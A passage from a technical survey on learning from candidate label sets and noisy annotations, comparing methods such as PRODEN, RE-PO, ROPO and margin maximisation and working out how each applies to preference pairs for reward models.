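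One substitute is the covering rate, the share of validation examples whose candidate set contains the classifier's prediction. It equals 1 minus the visible error that Cour and colleagues used. If every wrong label is equally likely to enter a set, their upper bound on the true error becomes exact, so a classifier with a higher covering rate is also more accurate. This guarantee does not extend to sets produced by people, who include some wrong labels more often than others, but in PLENCH, selecting by covering rate still gave good configurations in most cases.

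For preference marks, the covering rate is the rate of agreement with held-out marks. Suppose 20 per cent of marks are flipped at random. A reward model that orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly then agrees with 74 per cent of the marks, and one that orders 80 per cent correctly agrees with 68 per cent. The better model still leads, but by six points instead of ten. If the annotators share a bias, however, a model that has learned the bias can agree with more marks than one that orders the pairs correctly.

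### When the correct label may be missing

In noisy partial-label learning, methods that rely on the correct label being in the candidate set perform poorly. Peng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Separation Guided Candidate Label Reconstruction for Noisy Partial Label Learning*, tested PRODEN on CIFAR-10 with artificial candidate sets, in which each wrong label had a 30 per cent chance of being included. PRODEN's accuracy was 78 per cent when a fifth of the sets lacked the correct label, and 58 per cent when two fifths did.

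They also proved a bound on the extra error of a classifier trained on the average loss over each set. Its main term is

2M × (1 − (1 − ε)/α)

where ε is the share of sets without the correct label, α is the average size of the sets that have it, and M is the largest possible loss. The remaining terms shrink as the data grows, but this one does not. Small sets and few omissions both lower it.

The two versions of PLCIFAR10 offer a rough check. With α set to the average size of all sets, the bracket is about 0.80 for the pooled sets and 0.76 for the largest single sets, so the bound is slightly better for the largest single sets. ABS-GCE, an averaging method, does score about one point higher on those sets, but PRODEN, which tries to identify the correct label, scores 8 to 11 points lower. For methods like PRODEN, a missing correct label seems to do much more harm than a few extra wrong ones,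 which is an argument for pooling annotators.

Peng and colleagues repair a candidate set by comparing two predictions for the image. One is the classifier's own prediction, restricted to the candidates, and the other averages its predictions for similar images over all labels. Strong disagreement suggests that the correct label is outside the set, so the method replaces the set with the outside labels that the similar images support. If the predictions agree, it removes poorly supported candidates. In doubtful cases, it adds the most likely outside label and removes the least likely candidate until the classifier improves. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method beat the best earlier one by 11.57 points under severe noise.

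AI annotators can also supply candidate sets. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Noisy Partial Annotators*, had CLIP, a model that matches images to text, label each image several times with differently worded prompts. They pooled the answers into a set, which included the correct class if any prompt produced it. CLIP alone labelled about 31 per cent of satellite images correctly, and a network trained on its pooled labels reached 66 per cent. A method that assumes the correct label is always in the set reached only 9 per cent on the same sets. CLIP's errors were also harder to correct than random ones, because they followed patterns that a network could learn.

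### One hidden label behind every record

Separate methods for candidate sets, wrong labels and missing labels are awkward when one dataset contains all of them. Chen, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecise Label Learning*, treat every record as partial information about a hidden correct label. Training alternates between two steps, in a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation. The first step calculates how likely each label is, given the input and the record:

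P(y | x, record) ∝ P(y | x) × P(record | x, y)

The second step trains the model on all possible labels, weighted by these probabilities. Only the last factor depends on the kind of record. It is the function Wang, Ning and Roth use to describe both candidate sets and wrong labels. If an item has no record, this factor is the same for every label. If labels may be wrong, training can estimate it along with the classifier.

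In the best-of-five example, the strict set {B, D} gives B 73 per cent, D 27 per cent and the other answers nothing. If instead one set in ten omits the best answer, and annotators otherwise choose the members of a set at random, B gets 71 per cent, D 26 and A 2. If training on similar prompts later raises A's score from 1 to 6, A's share rises to about 75 per cent. Under the strict set, A's share would stay at zero regardless of the other data.

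Chen and colleagues report better accuracy than specialised methods on each kind of record, and good results on mixtures of them. Their framework still needs a believable model of the errors, and the marks alone are not always enough to build one. It also assumes that one label is correct, so it would treat "B and D are equally good" as uncertainty about which is better.

### Turning single labels into candidate sets

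Some methods apply partial-label learning to ordinary noisy labels by adding candidates to them. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning*, start with one possibly wrong label per image. On each pass through the data, their method, NPN, takes the recorded label and the network's current top prediction as candidates. It lowers the probability of every other label and counts how often each label has been a candidate. The more accurate version trains on the label with the highest count, weighted by that label's share of all counts.

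On CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent random errors, ordinary training reached 35.5 per cent accuracy. Lowering the network's scores for labels outside the candidate set gave most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 54.7 per cent. Choosing among the candidates raised it to 60.6, and training the network to give the same answer for distorted copies of an image raised it to 65.3. Adding more of the network's top predictions to the set lowered accuracy, because the correct label became harder to pick out. On three sets of images from web searches, NPN averaged 85.1 per cent, two points above the best competing method.

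Under the counting rule, the recorded label enters the set on every pass, so no other label can have a higher count. As published, the rule therefore never replaces a recorded label and only reduces its weight, to about half if the network always disagrees with it.

Saravanan, Manwani and Gandhi (2024), in *Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning*, study candidate sets that may lack the correct label. Their method, PALS, chooses a label for each image by a vote among the candidate sets of the 15 most similar images, and trains on the images whose chosen labels are most reliable. It then adds the network's top prediction to an image's original set if the prediction's confidence is high enough. In one run on CIFAR-100, with the correct label missing from 30 per cent of sets, PALS first selected 7,211 images, of which 56 per cent had the right label. By the end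 it selected 45,285 images, and 89 per cent had the right label. When half the sets lacked the correct label, PALS reached 74.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.3 per cent for the best competing method.

Saravanan and colleagues also compared PALS with two methods for single noisy labels, on three image collections with several human labels per image. With ten annotators, PALS beat the better of the two by 2.5 points on plants and 5.8 on seafloor images, but lost by 1.8 on plankton. With three annotators instead of ten, its accuracy changed by about a point at most. The vote used the frequency of each label as well as the set of candidates, so some of the advantage may come from the counts.

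*PASTA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Three models, each pretrained differently, predict a class for every item. Their predictions form the candidate set, and the loss weights each candidate by its votes. The method then discards suspicious labels, adds confident predictions and retrains the three models. PASTA beat the strongest competing method by 1.1 points on average. In tests at the highest noise levels, the two losses that use the candidate sets added 1.7 points, while the cycle of correcting labels and retraining added 9.6.

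### The same rules with two labels

Most of NPN has no effect on preference pairs. If the mark and the model's prediction agree, the candidate set has one member and training is ordinary. If they disagree, the set is {A, B}, which leaves no other label whose probability could be lowered, so the step that gave NPN most of its gain does nothing. NPN still gives less weight to marks that repeatedly disagree with the model's predictions. This helps when those marks are flipped, but hurts when they are correct marks on pairs that are hard for the model.

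The repair rule of Peng and colleagues does carry over, in a cruder form. The only label outside {B} is A, so rebuilding the set means reversing the mark. Reversing every mark the test flags reduces the number of flips only if more than half of the flagged marks are flips. Suppose 200 of 1,000 marks are flips and the test flags 140 of them. If it also flags 80 correct marks, reversing all the flagged marks leaves 140 flips, the 60 that the test missed and 80 new ones. If it flags 160 correct marks instead, reversal leaves 220 flips, more than at the start.

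PALS softens its training labels by spreading half of the probability evenly over all classes. Without this step, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75 to 66 per cent when half the correct labels were missing. With two classes, the same setting would give every preferred answer a target of 75 per cent and the other answer 25 per cent. Training a reward model on these targets would push the score gap on every pair towards 1.1. The model might order answers better, but the size of the gap would no longer reflect how much better the preferred answer was.

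Many of these methods also depend on distorting images without changing their labels. PALS lost about two points on CIFAR-100 without the requirement that weakly and strongly distorted copies of an image get the same label. Text has no equally safe distortion, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

PASTA's vote counts transfer to preference data more easily than its candidate sets. If three annotators split 2 to 1 on a pair, the candidate set {A, B} provides no information, but the weighted loss trains the model toward giving the majority's choice a probability of two thirds. This requires several annotations of the same pair, which most preference datasets do not have.

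## Updating confidence in each label

Most preference pairs have only one annotation, so there are no votes to count. Confidence updating instead uses the model's own predictions, which exist for every pair. It gives each possible label a weight, trains on the weighted labels, and then uses the improved model to revise the weights. This works well on candidate sets, but on preference pairs the same formula has no effect unless it includes an estimate of how often annotators are wrong.

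### The PRODEN update

PRODEN, the algorithm that did well in the PLENCH comparison, is a simple version of the idea. Lv and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Each candidate starts with the same weight, 1/|S|. Labels outside the set have a weight of zero throughout.
2. The network trains on a batch of examples, with the loss for each candidate multiplied by its weight.
3. Each candidate's new weight is its predicted probability divided by the candidates' total.
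4. The new weights apply the next time the example comes up, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

With g for a predicted probability, the third step is

w(j) = g(j) / (sum of g over all candidates)

In the news photograph example, suppose the model gives the face probabilities of 0.5 for Anna, 0.2 for Boris, 0.1 for Chen and 0.2 for Dmitri, whom the caption does not name. Under cross-entropy, the push on a label's score equals its weight minus its predicted probability, and a positive push raises the score.

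| Label | Probability | Push with equal weights | PRODEN weight | Push with PRODEN weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| Boris | 0.2 | +0.13 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Chen | 0.1 | +0.23 | 0.125 | +0.025 |
| Dmitri | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

Equal weights move the three candidates' scores closer together, which lowers Anna's. PRODEN's weights raise all three scores, Anna's the most. If each score moves by the full amount of its push, Anna's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.54 and her weight from 0.625 to 0.64.

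In the last column, each candidate's push is its probability times (1 − G)/G, where G is the candidates' total probability. Here G is 0.8, so the factor is 0.25. The pushes come entirely from the probability that the model still gives to labels outside the set. They shrink as that probability does, so a single photograph could leave the model undecided between Anna and Boris. Other photographs have to settle the question. Every caption that omits Boris lowers his score for similar faces, and the next update then lowers his weight in the first photograph.

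The equal starting weights work only if the network begins to favour the right candidates by itself. Lv and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn frequent patterns first. The correct label is usually the frequent pattern, provided that no wrong label appears with it every time. The weights then preserve and strengthen the network's early preference for it.

Three variants of the algorithm show why the gradual revision matters. One gives all the weight to the leading candidate at every step, and another keeps the weights equal. Both were less accurate than PRODEN. The third updates the weights only once every 100 passes through the data, which gives the network time to fit the poor early weights. On Synthetic Control, a small dataset in which each wrong label had a 70 per cent chance of being a candidate, this variant reached 48.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.0 per cent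 for PRODEN. On the faces from *Lost*, the figures were 68.1 and 76.6 per cent.

The slow variant resembles the method PRODEN developed from, an expectation-maximisation procedure that Jin and Ghahramani published in the early 2000s. Newer methods are more accurate than PRODEN on some data. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* tested PRODEN on ten datasets, where it had the highest accuracy on one and trailed the best method by 0.2 to 9.7 points on the others.

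### Why the formula has no effect on a pair

Suppose that a reward model gives answer A a probability p of being the better one, so B has 1 − p. If both answers are candidates, A's new weight is

p / (p + (1 − p)) = p

The weight equals the prediction, so the push is p − p = 0. The rule from the last example gives the same result, because the two candidates are the only labels and no probability is left outside the set. This holds for every value of p, so the model's prediction stays the same whether it gives A 50 per cent or 99 per cent.

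PRODEN was not designed for pairs, since Lv and colleagues assume more than two classes. The published algorithm would have only a weak effect on pairs, because its weights lag behind the model. It would pull every prediction towards 50 per cent in the first pass, and towards the previous pass's prediction after that. Neither target contains information about which answer is better.

If the marked answer is the only candidate, its weight is 1 and PRODEN trains on it as an ordinary label. PRODEN can therefore either fully accept a mark that may be wrong or ignore it. Trusting the mark partially requires a probability that it is correct.

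### RE-PO

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, supplies that probability. It uses the earlier two-layer description of an annotator, who has a hidden preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model and a reliability r, the chance that the recorded label matches that preference. (Here r no longer denotes a score.) If s is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the other answer, the model's probability for the recorded preference is p = σ(s). Training alternates between two steps.

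The E-step computes the confidence w, which is the probability that the record is correct given the model's prediction and the annotator's reliability:

w = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The M-step trains the language model with the record counted as correct to the extent w and as a flip to the extent 1 − w:

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The method also sets each annotator's reliability, r, to the average confidence in that annotator's records. Averaging over the whole dataset after every training step would be slow, so the practical version moves r a tenth of the way towards the annotator's average in the current batch.

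Suppose an annotator with reliability r = 0.9 contributed three records to a batch, with score gaps of 2, 0 and −3. The negative gap means the model scores the rejected answer higher. The confidences are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.31, which average 0.73, and the reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

### The shift in log-odds

The E-step becomes simpler when written in odds. Dividing w by 1 − w removes the denominator:

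w / (1 − w) = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / (1 − r)]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is just the score gap s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log-odds of w = s + log(r / (1 − r))

RE-PO therefore takes the model's own log-odds and shifts them towards the recorded label by a fixed amount that depends only on the annotator. For r = 0.9 the shift is log 9, or about 2.2. The push towards the recorded label is the confidence minus the current prediction:

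push = σ(s + log(r / (1 − r))) − σ(s)

DPO counts every record as certain, so its push is 1 − σ(s). Both methods multiply the push by the same constant.

| Score gap s | Confidence w | RE-PO push, r = 0.9 | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

DPO and RE-PO push the model by similar amounts when it favors the recorded label or neither label. When it favors the opposite label, DPO pushes harder as the gap becomes more negative, while RE-PO's push peaks at 0.50, at a gap of about −1.1, and then weakens.

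Changing the reliability r moves RE-PO between the two treatments that PRODEN allows. At r = 1, the shift is infinite and RE-PO is the same as DPO. At r = 0.5, the shift is zero, so the confidence equals the prediction and the push disappears, just as it does when both answers are candidates.

With the correct value of r, the annotator's reliability, RE-PO also corrects the size of the score gap. Suppose ten similar pairs have nine correct records and one flip, and the model already gives the better answers a lead of 3. Under DPO, the nine correct records push the lead up with a combined strength of 0.43 and the flip pushes it down with a strength of 0.95, so the lead shrinks to 2.2. Under RE-PO, the strengths are 0.38 up and 0.26 down, so the lead keeps growing. An annotator with r = 0.9 would flip 10 per cent of records even if every hidden preference were certain, so the flip is no reason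 to doubt which answers are better.

### Low confidence does not reverse the training

In Cao and colleagues' update rule, the shift is positive as long as r is above 0.5, so the confidence w is always larger than the model's prediction p and the push always points towards the recorded label. At a gap of −6, for example, w is only 0.02 and p is 0.002, so the push shrinks almost to nothing but keeps its direction. The rule therefore does not support their claim that, as the confidence in a noisy label approaches zero, the second term of the loss dominates and "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference".

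The loss is smallest where p equals w, and training raises p toward w. The second term dominates the loss at such a gap, but a term's share of the loss does not determine the direction of training.

One of their published examples shows the difference. The prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single number from 1 to 14. The dataset's preferred answer gives the right number, then continues with a long series of invented exercises, several of them wrong. The rejected answer gives the number and one line of explanation. RE-PO's confidence in this record was 0.037. If the reliability was 0.9, the model's own probability for the recorded preference was about 0.004, and the update still pushed towards the rambling answer with a strength of 0.03. DPO's push would have been about 30 times as strong.

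A reversal is possible in two other situations. If an annotator's estimated reliability falls below 0.5, the shift becomes negative, and every record from that annotator counts as evidence for the opposite answer. A reversal can also occur if the confidence isn't updated during training. If it stays at 0.31 while the model memorises the record and p climbs to 0.50, the push becomes −0.19 and lowers the prediction again. RE-PO's published algorithm recomputes the confidence for every batch, which prevents this correction. In principle, training on one flipped pair for long enough would still teach the model the flip, though this is unlikely in a single pass through the data.

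The correction has to come from other examples. Because all pairs share the same network, correct records on similar pairs also lower the model's probability for the flipped record. As that probability falls, the flipped record's resistance to correction weakens, whereas under DPO it grows. In PRODEN, likewise, the model uses other photographs to choose between Anna and Boris. This works only if most records on similar pairs are correct. If six out of ten are flipped, the model learns the wrong order, and RE-PO then treats the four correct records as suspect.

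### Estimating the reliabilities

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its preference probabilities equal the true ones, and if those probabilities are not all exactly one half. With the model's probabilities fixed, the likelihood of an annotator's records, as a function of the reliability r, has a single peak at the true reliability, and each update moves the estimate towards it.

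The assumption that the model is calibrated is demanding, because calibration requires the information that the method is supposed to find. Suppose that every pair has a true score gap of 1 and the annotator's reliability is 0.9, so that the annotator chooses the better answer 68 per cent of the time. A calibrated model gives that answer a probability of 73 per cent, which leads to the correct reliability estimate of 0.9. An overconfident model that gives it 95 per cent leads to an estimate of 0.70. A model that has learned the 68 per cent in the data leads to an estimate of 1, so the annotator appears flawless. Annotators who share a bias can also look reliable once the model has learned the bias from them.

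The controlled test of the theorem used easy conditions. Cao and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and copies of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers with AI-written ratings. They treated GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth and flipped a chosen share of them at random. The estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability. In a test with two simulated annotators, it stayed level for the annotator whose labels were left alone and fell for the annotator whose labels were corrupted. Random flips at a constant rate are the easiest kind of error for a model to separate from a real pattern.

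The estimates depended more on the starting value on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. Most reliabilities ended up close to 1, but some were clearly lower. Those stayed low when the starting value was raised from 0.80 to 0.99, which suggests that the method does find annotators whose records fit badly with the rest. But the higher start also moved the main group closer to 1. According to the theorem, the starting value should not matter in the end, so a normal training run was apparently too short to remove its effect.

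### RE-PO's results

For their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four existing methods and with the RE-PO version of each. The existing methods were DPO; IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a fixed target gap; and SimPO and CPO, which need no reference model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

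| Method | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved every combination by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But we can learn little about human errors from these results, because reward models had chosen the preferred answers in both training sets. The data also had no information about annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the records as coming from one annotator with a single reliability. The experiments therefore didn't use differences between annotators, which the method is designed to use.

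Some of the gains may come from a change in the loss rather than from handling noise. To apply RE-PO to a loss that is not based on a probability, Cao and colleagues construct a probability from the difference between the loss for the recorded order and the loss for the reverse order. For IPO, the squared terms cancel in this difference, leaving a term proportional to the gap. The new loss is therefore logistic, like DPO's, and lacks IPO's fixed target, so the IPO rows compare two different losses as well as two ways of weighting the records.

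At the beginning of training, RE-PO is nearly the same as label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every record as equally likely to be correct, for example 90 per cent, whatever the model predicts. This is because all score gaps are close to zero at that point, so every confidence is close to r. The two methods stay similar while the gaps stay small. In these experiments β was 0.01, so a score gap of 1 required a change of 100 in the log-odds between two answers. Long answers reach such values more easily, because the change adds up over all their words. That may be why the preferred answer is long and rambling in both of the low-confidence records that Cao and colleagues print.

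The results depended heavily on the settings. With Mistral-7B and DPO, a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1 produced the 35.5 per cent.

| Setting changed | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Starting reliability 0.99 | 30.9 |
| Starting reliability 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Starting reliability 0.55 | 31.4 |
| Update rate 0.01 | 30.1 |
| Update rate 0.5 | 33.4 |
| Update rate 1 | 31.1 |

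All of these are above standard DPO's 28.5 per cent, but most of the alternatives lose more than half of the seven-point gain. On the raw win rate, an update rate of 0.01 gave 27.2 per cent, below DPO's 28.6. The main experiments used the settings that scored best on this benchmark, so part of the largest gain probably comes from tuning. Someone with a new dataset would not know in advance to start at 0.9.

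MultiPref is the more relevant test because its records come from people and include who made each one. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 30.2 to 32.9 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 36.3 to 40.4 per cent with Llama-3-8B, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. These gains of three to four points on human data are smaller than the headline figure but easier to believe. RE-PO also added little training time on average, about 11 per cent, although the RE-PO version of SimPO took 32 to 40 per cent longer.

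### Iterative Data Smoothing

Two methods from 2024 adjusted the influence of each record without modelling annotators. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, revise the labels themselves while training a reward model. After each pass through the data, the new label is a mixture of the old label and the model's prediction:

new label = 0.3 × old label + 0.7 × prediction

If a flipped record starts with a label of 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 after the first pass, the label becomes 0.51. If the prediction falls to 0.2 in the second pass, the label becomes 0.29. Each revision removes 70 per cent of the difference between label and prediction, so the push towards the record weakens but keeps its direction, as in RE-PO. However, RE-PO uses the recorded label again at every step, while only 2.7 per cent of the original label is left after three rounds of smoothing.

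This method was designed to handle chance rather than careless annotators. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compares the first answer with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favours the worse answer 27 per cent of the time. When it does, standard training drives the third answer's score towards infinity, and a policy trained on these scores would choose that answer. With smoothing, the label of the single comparison moves to about one half before it has changed the scores much, while the thousand comparisons change the scores of the first two answers quickly enough for the model to learn from them.

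The protection depends on a suitable learning rate and a sensible stopping point. In the mathematical analysis, a pair with conflicting records has only one resting point, where both answers have the same score, so a reward model that trained forever would lose the information in its data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found it helpful to return after each pass to the version of the model that did best on a validation set. They also designed a variant that keeps the labels and reduces the weight of doubtful records, down to zero where the model's scores contradict the record. The true scores are a resting point of that variant, but it did worse in practice.

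The main experiments used a public set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, but replaced the human choices with random draws based on the scores of a large reward model, so the true scores were known. Standard reward models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while the test loss of the smoothed ones kept falling. Language models trained against the standard reward models started to lose true score after a few thousand steps, while those trained against the smoothed ones kept gaining. All the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments show that smoothing helps with close calls and rare comparisons, but they did not test whether it also removes human mistakes.

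### ROPO

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a gentler loss with the removal of suspicious records. It adds a second term to DPO's loss, equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the record. This term weakens the push when that probability is high. With the paper's usual setting, and with the maximum scaled to 1, the push is 1.00 at a score gap of 0, 0.39 at −3 and 0.26 at −6. Unlike RE-PO's push, which fades away, it levels off at about a quarter.

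The added term tolerates random flips because its minimum does not depend on the flip rate when fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The best solution then gives the more popular answer a probability of 1, whether 51 or 99 per cent of people prefer it, which limits the term's use. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of DPO's loss partly to reduce this effect. The effect may not harm a language model that only has to learn which answer is better, but a reward model trained this way would not learn how strong each preference is.

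ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the 20 per cent of records with the highest loss. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, 60 per cent of the records discarded using ROPO's new loss were flips, compared with 34 per cent using DPO's loss. For each discarded record, ROPO generates new answers to the same prompt, pairs them with the original answers, and labels the original answer in each pair as the better one. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.

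The table gives win rates in per cent for Mistral-7B. GPT-4 judged the dialogue models against an older OpenAI model and the summarisation models against the preferred summaries in the dataset.

| Labels flipped on purpose | DPO, dialogue | ROPO, dialogue | DPO, summaries | ROPO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 91.1 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| 20% | 86.2 | 88.6 | 56.8 | 77.8 |
| 40% | 82.7 | 87.7 | 49.6 | 75.8 |

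ROPO loses only about three points when 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, while DPO loses between 8 and 13. Liang and colleagues take ROPO's 16-point lead on summaries, when no flips are added, as a sign that the original data is very noisy. The lead could also come from the new pairs, which teach the model to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. This could help the model when its answers are judged against the dataset's, even if every original label were correct.

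On the dialogue data, handling noise raised the win rate when there was a lot of noise and slightly lowered it when there was not. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the added loss term raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3, discarding records raised it to 88.1, and the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7. Without added flips, the first two parts together scored 89.4, a little below DPO, and only the new pairs brought ROPO ahead.

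Label smoothing had mixed results in these tests. One version fell from 76.3 per cent without added flips to 58.9 per cent when 40 per cent of labels were flipped, far below DPO on the same dialogue data. Another version, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, fell only from 87.0 to 83.2 per cent and ended slightly above DPO. Liang and colleagues point out that this version fully tolerates noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right. ROPO has a similar weakness, since the user must choose what share of records to discard without knowing how many are wrong. Discarding a fifth is too little when 40 per cent of labels are flipped and too much when the data is clean.

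### Reliability from several annotators' votes

RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability using the predictions of a model that learns from those same annotators. When several people have labelled the same pair, their votes can replace the predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) runs expectation-maximisation on the votes before the language model trains on them. Each vote is for the first answer, the second answer, or a tie. For each annotator, the method estimates a table of probabilities for every combination of true preference and recorded vote, so it can detect annotators who call too many pairs a tie.

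Suppose that one annotator with a reliability of 0.9 marks A, two annotators with a reliability of 0.6 mark B, and nobody votes for a tie. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

The probability that A is better is therefore 80 per cent, even though B has more votes. Huang and colleagues train on the more probable answer and leave out pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

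They then weight each pair by how well the reliable annotators agree, but this second step uses the reliabilities differently. It adds them up instead of multiplying odds, which gives A 0.9 out of 2.1, or 43 per cent. The example counts as almost evenly split and gets nearly the lowest weight, despite the 80 per cent from the first step. The lowest weight is also fairly high. The formula is

weight = ½ × (tanh(agreement / λ) + 1)

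where the agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and λ is a setting. An even split gives a weight of 0.5, and no pair can exceed 1, so a unanimous pair never counts more than twice as much as one on which the annotators are divided. RE-PO's push can fall to a fiftieth of DPO's.

Estimating annotators' reliability from their votes does not require a calibrated model, and a language model that has memorised flipped labels cannot make the annotators who gave them look reliable. However, this method needs several annotators to mark every pair. With only one mark per pair, an annotator's marks can again be compared only with the model's predictions.

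## Maximising the margin

Confidence updating gives each possible label some weight. Margin maximisation picks one label and trains the model until that label scores higher than every other by a set amount. Picking the right label is the hard part when there is a set of candidates. But in a preference pair, the annotator has already picked one, so a margin only changes how far apart the two scores end up and cannot be used to identify pairs the annotator labelled wrongly.

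### Two margins for candidate sets

Partial-label learning took its margins from the support vector machine, a classifier that gives every label a score and tries to make the correct label lead by at least 1. The hinge loss measures how far the lead falls short:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − lead)

A candidate set does not reveal the correct label, so the lead needs a new definition. Nguyen and Caruana proposed one in 2008, which we can call the set margin:

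set margin = best score inside the set − best score outside it

Yu and Zhang (2016), in *Maximum margin partial label learning*, objected that this ignores the differences between candidates. Their label margin compares one candidate, which the algorithm presumes to be correct, with every other label:

label margin = score of the presumed label − best score of any other label

Suppose the candidates for a face are Anna, Boris and Chen, with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.5, and Dmitri, whom the caption does not name, scores 0.2. The set margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Training to increase it raises Boris's score and lowers Dmitri's. If the algorithm assumes the face is Boris's, the label margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training to increase it raises Boris's score and lowers Anna's. Training on the label margin therefore does more harm if the face is actually Anna's.

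The set margin also involves a guess, since it raises only the highest-scoring candidate. This makes the loss non-convex, so training can reach different solutions from different starting points (Bhattacharjee and Manwani, 2019, *Online Algorithms for Multiclass Classification using Partial Labels*). They compared it with a loss that averages the candidates' scores. On handwritten digits, the set margin did much better with two or four candidates per image, but averaging did best with six or eight. A larger set contains more wrong labels that the model could pick early in training.

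The set margin can also improve a confidence-updating method. In *Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning with Margin Adjustment*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a version based on probabilities instead of scores to PRODEN. On a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy rose from 90.6 to 93.2 per cent when each wrong label had a 10 per cent chance of being a candidate, and from 77.2 to 81.6 per cent when the chance was 90 per cent. This term penalises the model when its top prediction is outside the candidate set, so it relies on the excluded labels being wrong.

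### How an early guess becomes fixed

Yu and Zhang's algorithm has to find the labels and the classifier together, so it alternates between them:

1. It assigns each example one of its candidates. All candidates in a set cost the same at this point, but the algorithm has to meet a target number of examples for each class, which it estimates by splitting each example equally among its candidates.
2. It trains a support vector machine as if the assigned labels were correct.
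3. It computes the hinge loss that each candidate would have as the presumed label, and reassigns the labels to minimise the total, with the same class targets.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

Because the costs in step 1 are equal, every assignment that meets the class targets has the same total cost. The first labels are therefore largely arbitrary.

The next step, training on the chosen labels, can make them hard to change. In the example above, the loss is 0.8 for Boris and 1.2 for Anna, a difference of 0.4. If training on Boris raises his score to 1 above Anna's, the losses become 0 and 2. The label can still change if other photographs alter the scores of similar faces, and the class targets can force a switch if too many faces have been labelled Boris. Yu and Zhang prove that the objective never rises from one step to the next, so the procedure settles,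 but it can settle on wrong labels.

To reduce that risk, they start with a very small penalty for falling short of the margin and raise it by up to half each round. A small penalty keeps the classifier simple at first, so it follows patterns that many examples share instead of fitting every arbitrary label.

The label margin beat the set margin on five of six real-world datasets and tied on the sixth. On the faces from *Lost*, it reached 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.9 for the set margin and 83.8 for a support vector machine trained on the correct labels. It still assigned the wrong final label to 14 per cent of the training faces and to 27 per cent of the examples in a dataset of objects in images.

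It did worse in an artificial test where every example had one wrong candidate, with 5 wins, 14 ties and 23 losses against the set margin. In the other artificial tests, at least 30 per cent of the examples had a single, certain label. Those examples probably helped to correct the arbitrary first guesses.

Lyu, Feng and Lang (2018), in *A Self-paced Regularization Framework for Partial-Label Learning*, tried to stop early errors from spreading by learning the easy examples first. An example with loss L gets the weight 1 − L/λ, or zero if L exceeds λ, and λ grows during training. At λ = 0.6, an example with a loss of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.5, while the face presumed to be Boris, with a loss of 0.8, gets no weight until λ exceeds its loss. Accuracy on *Lost* rose from 73.2 per cent with the original method to 74.9 per cent. But Yu and Zhang had reported 76.7 per cent for the original method,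 so the gain of 1.7 points is smaller than the 3.5-point difference between the two tests of that method.

### The margin of a preference pair

If an annotator marks A, the candidate set is {A} and B is the only other label. The set margin and the label margin then both equal the score gap s = r(A) − r(B). Both methods treat the mark as certain and have no label left to identify.

If both answers are candidates, there is no label outside the set for the set margin to compare them with. The label margin becomes the lead of whichever answer the model already scores higher. Training would widen that lead, for example from 0.1 to 1, without any evidence from an annotator. If the annotator had marked the pair "equal", training would turn a tie into a clear preference.

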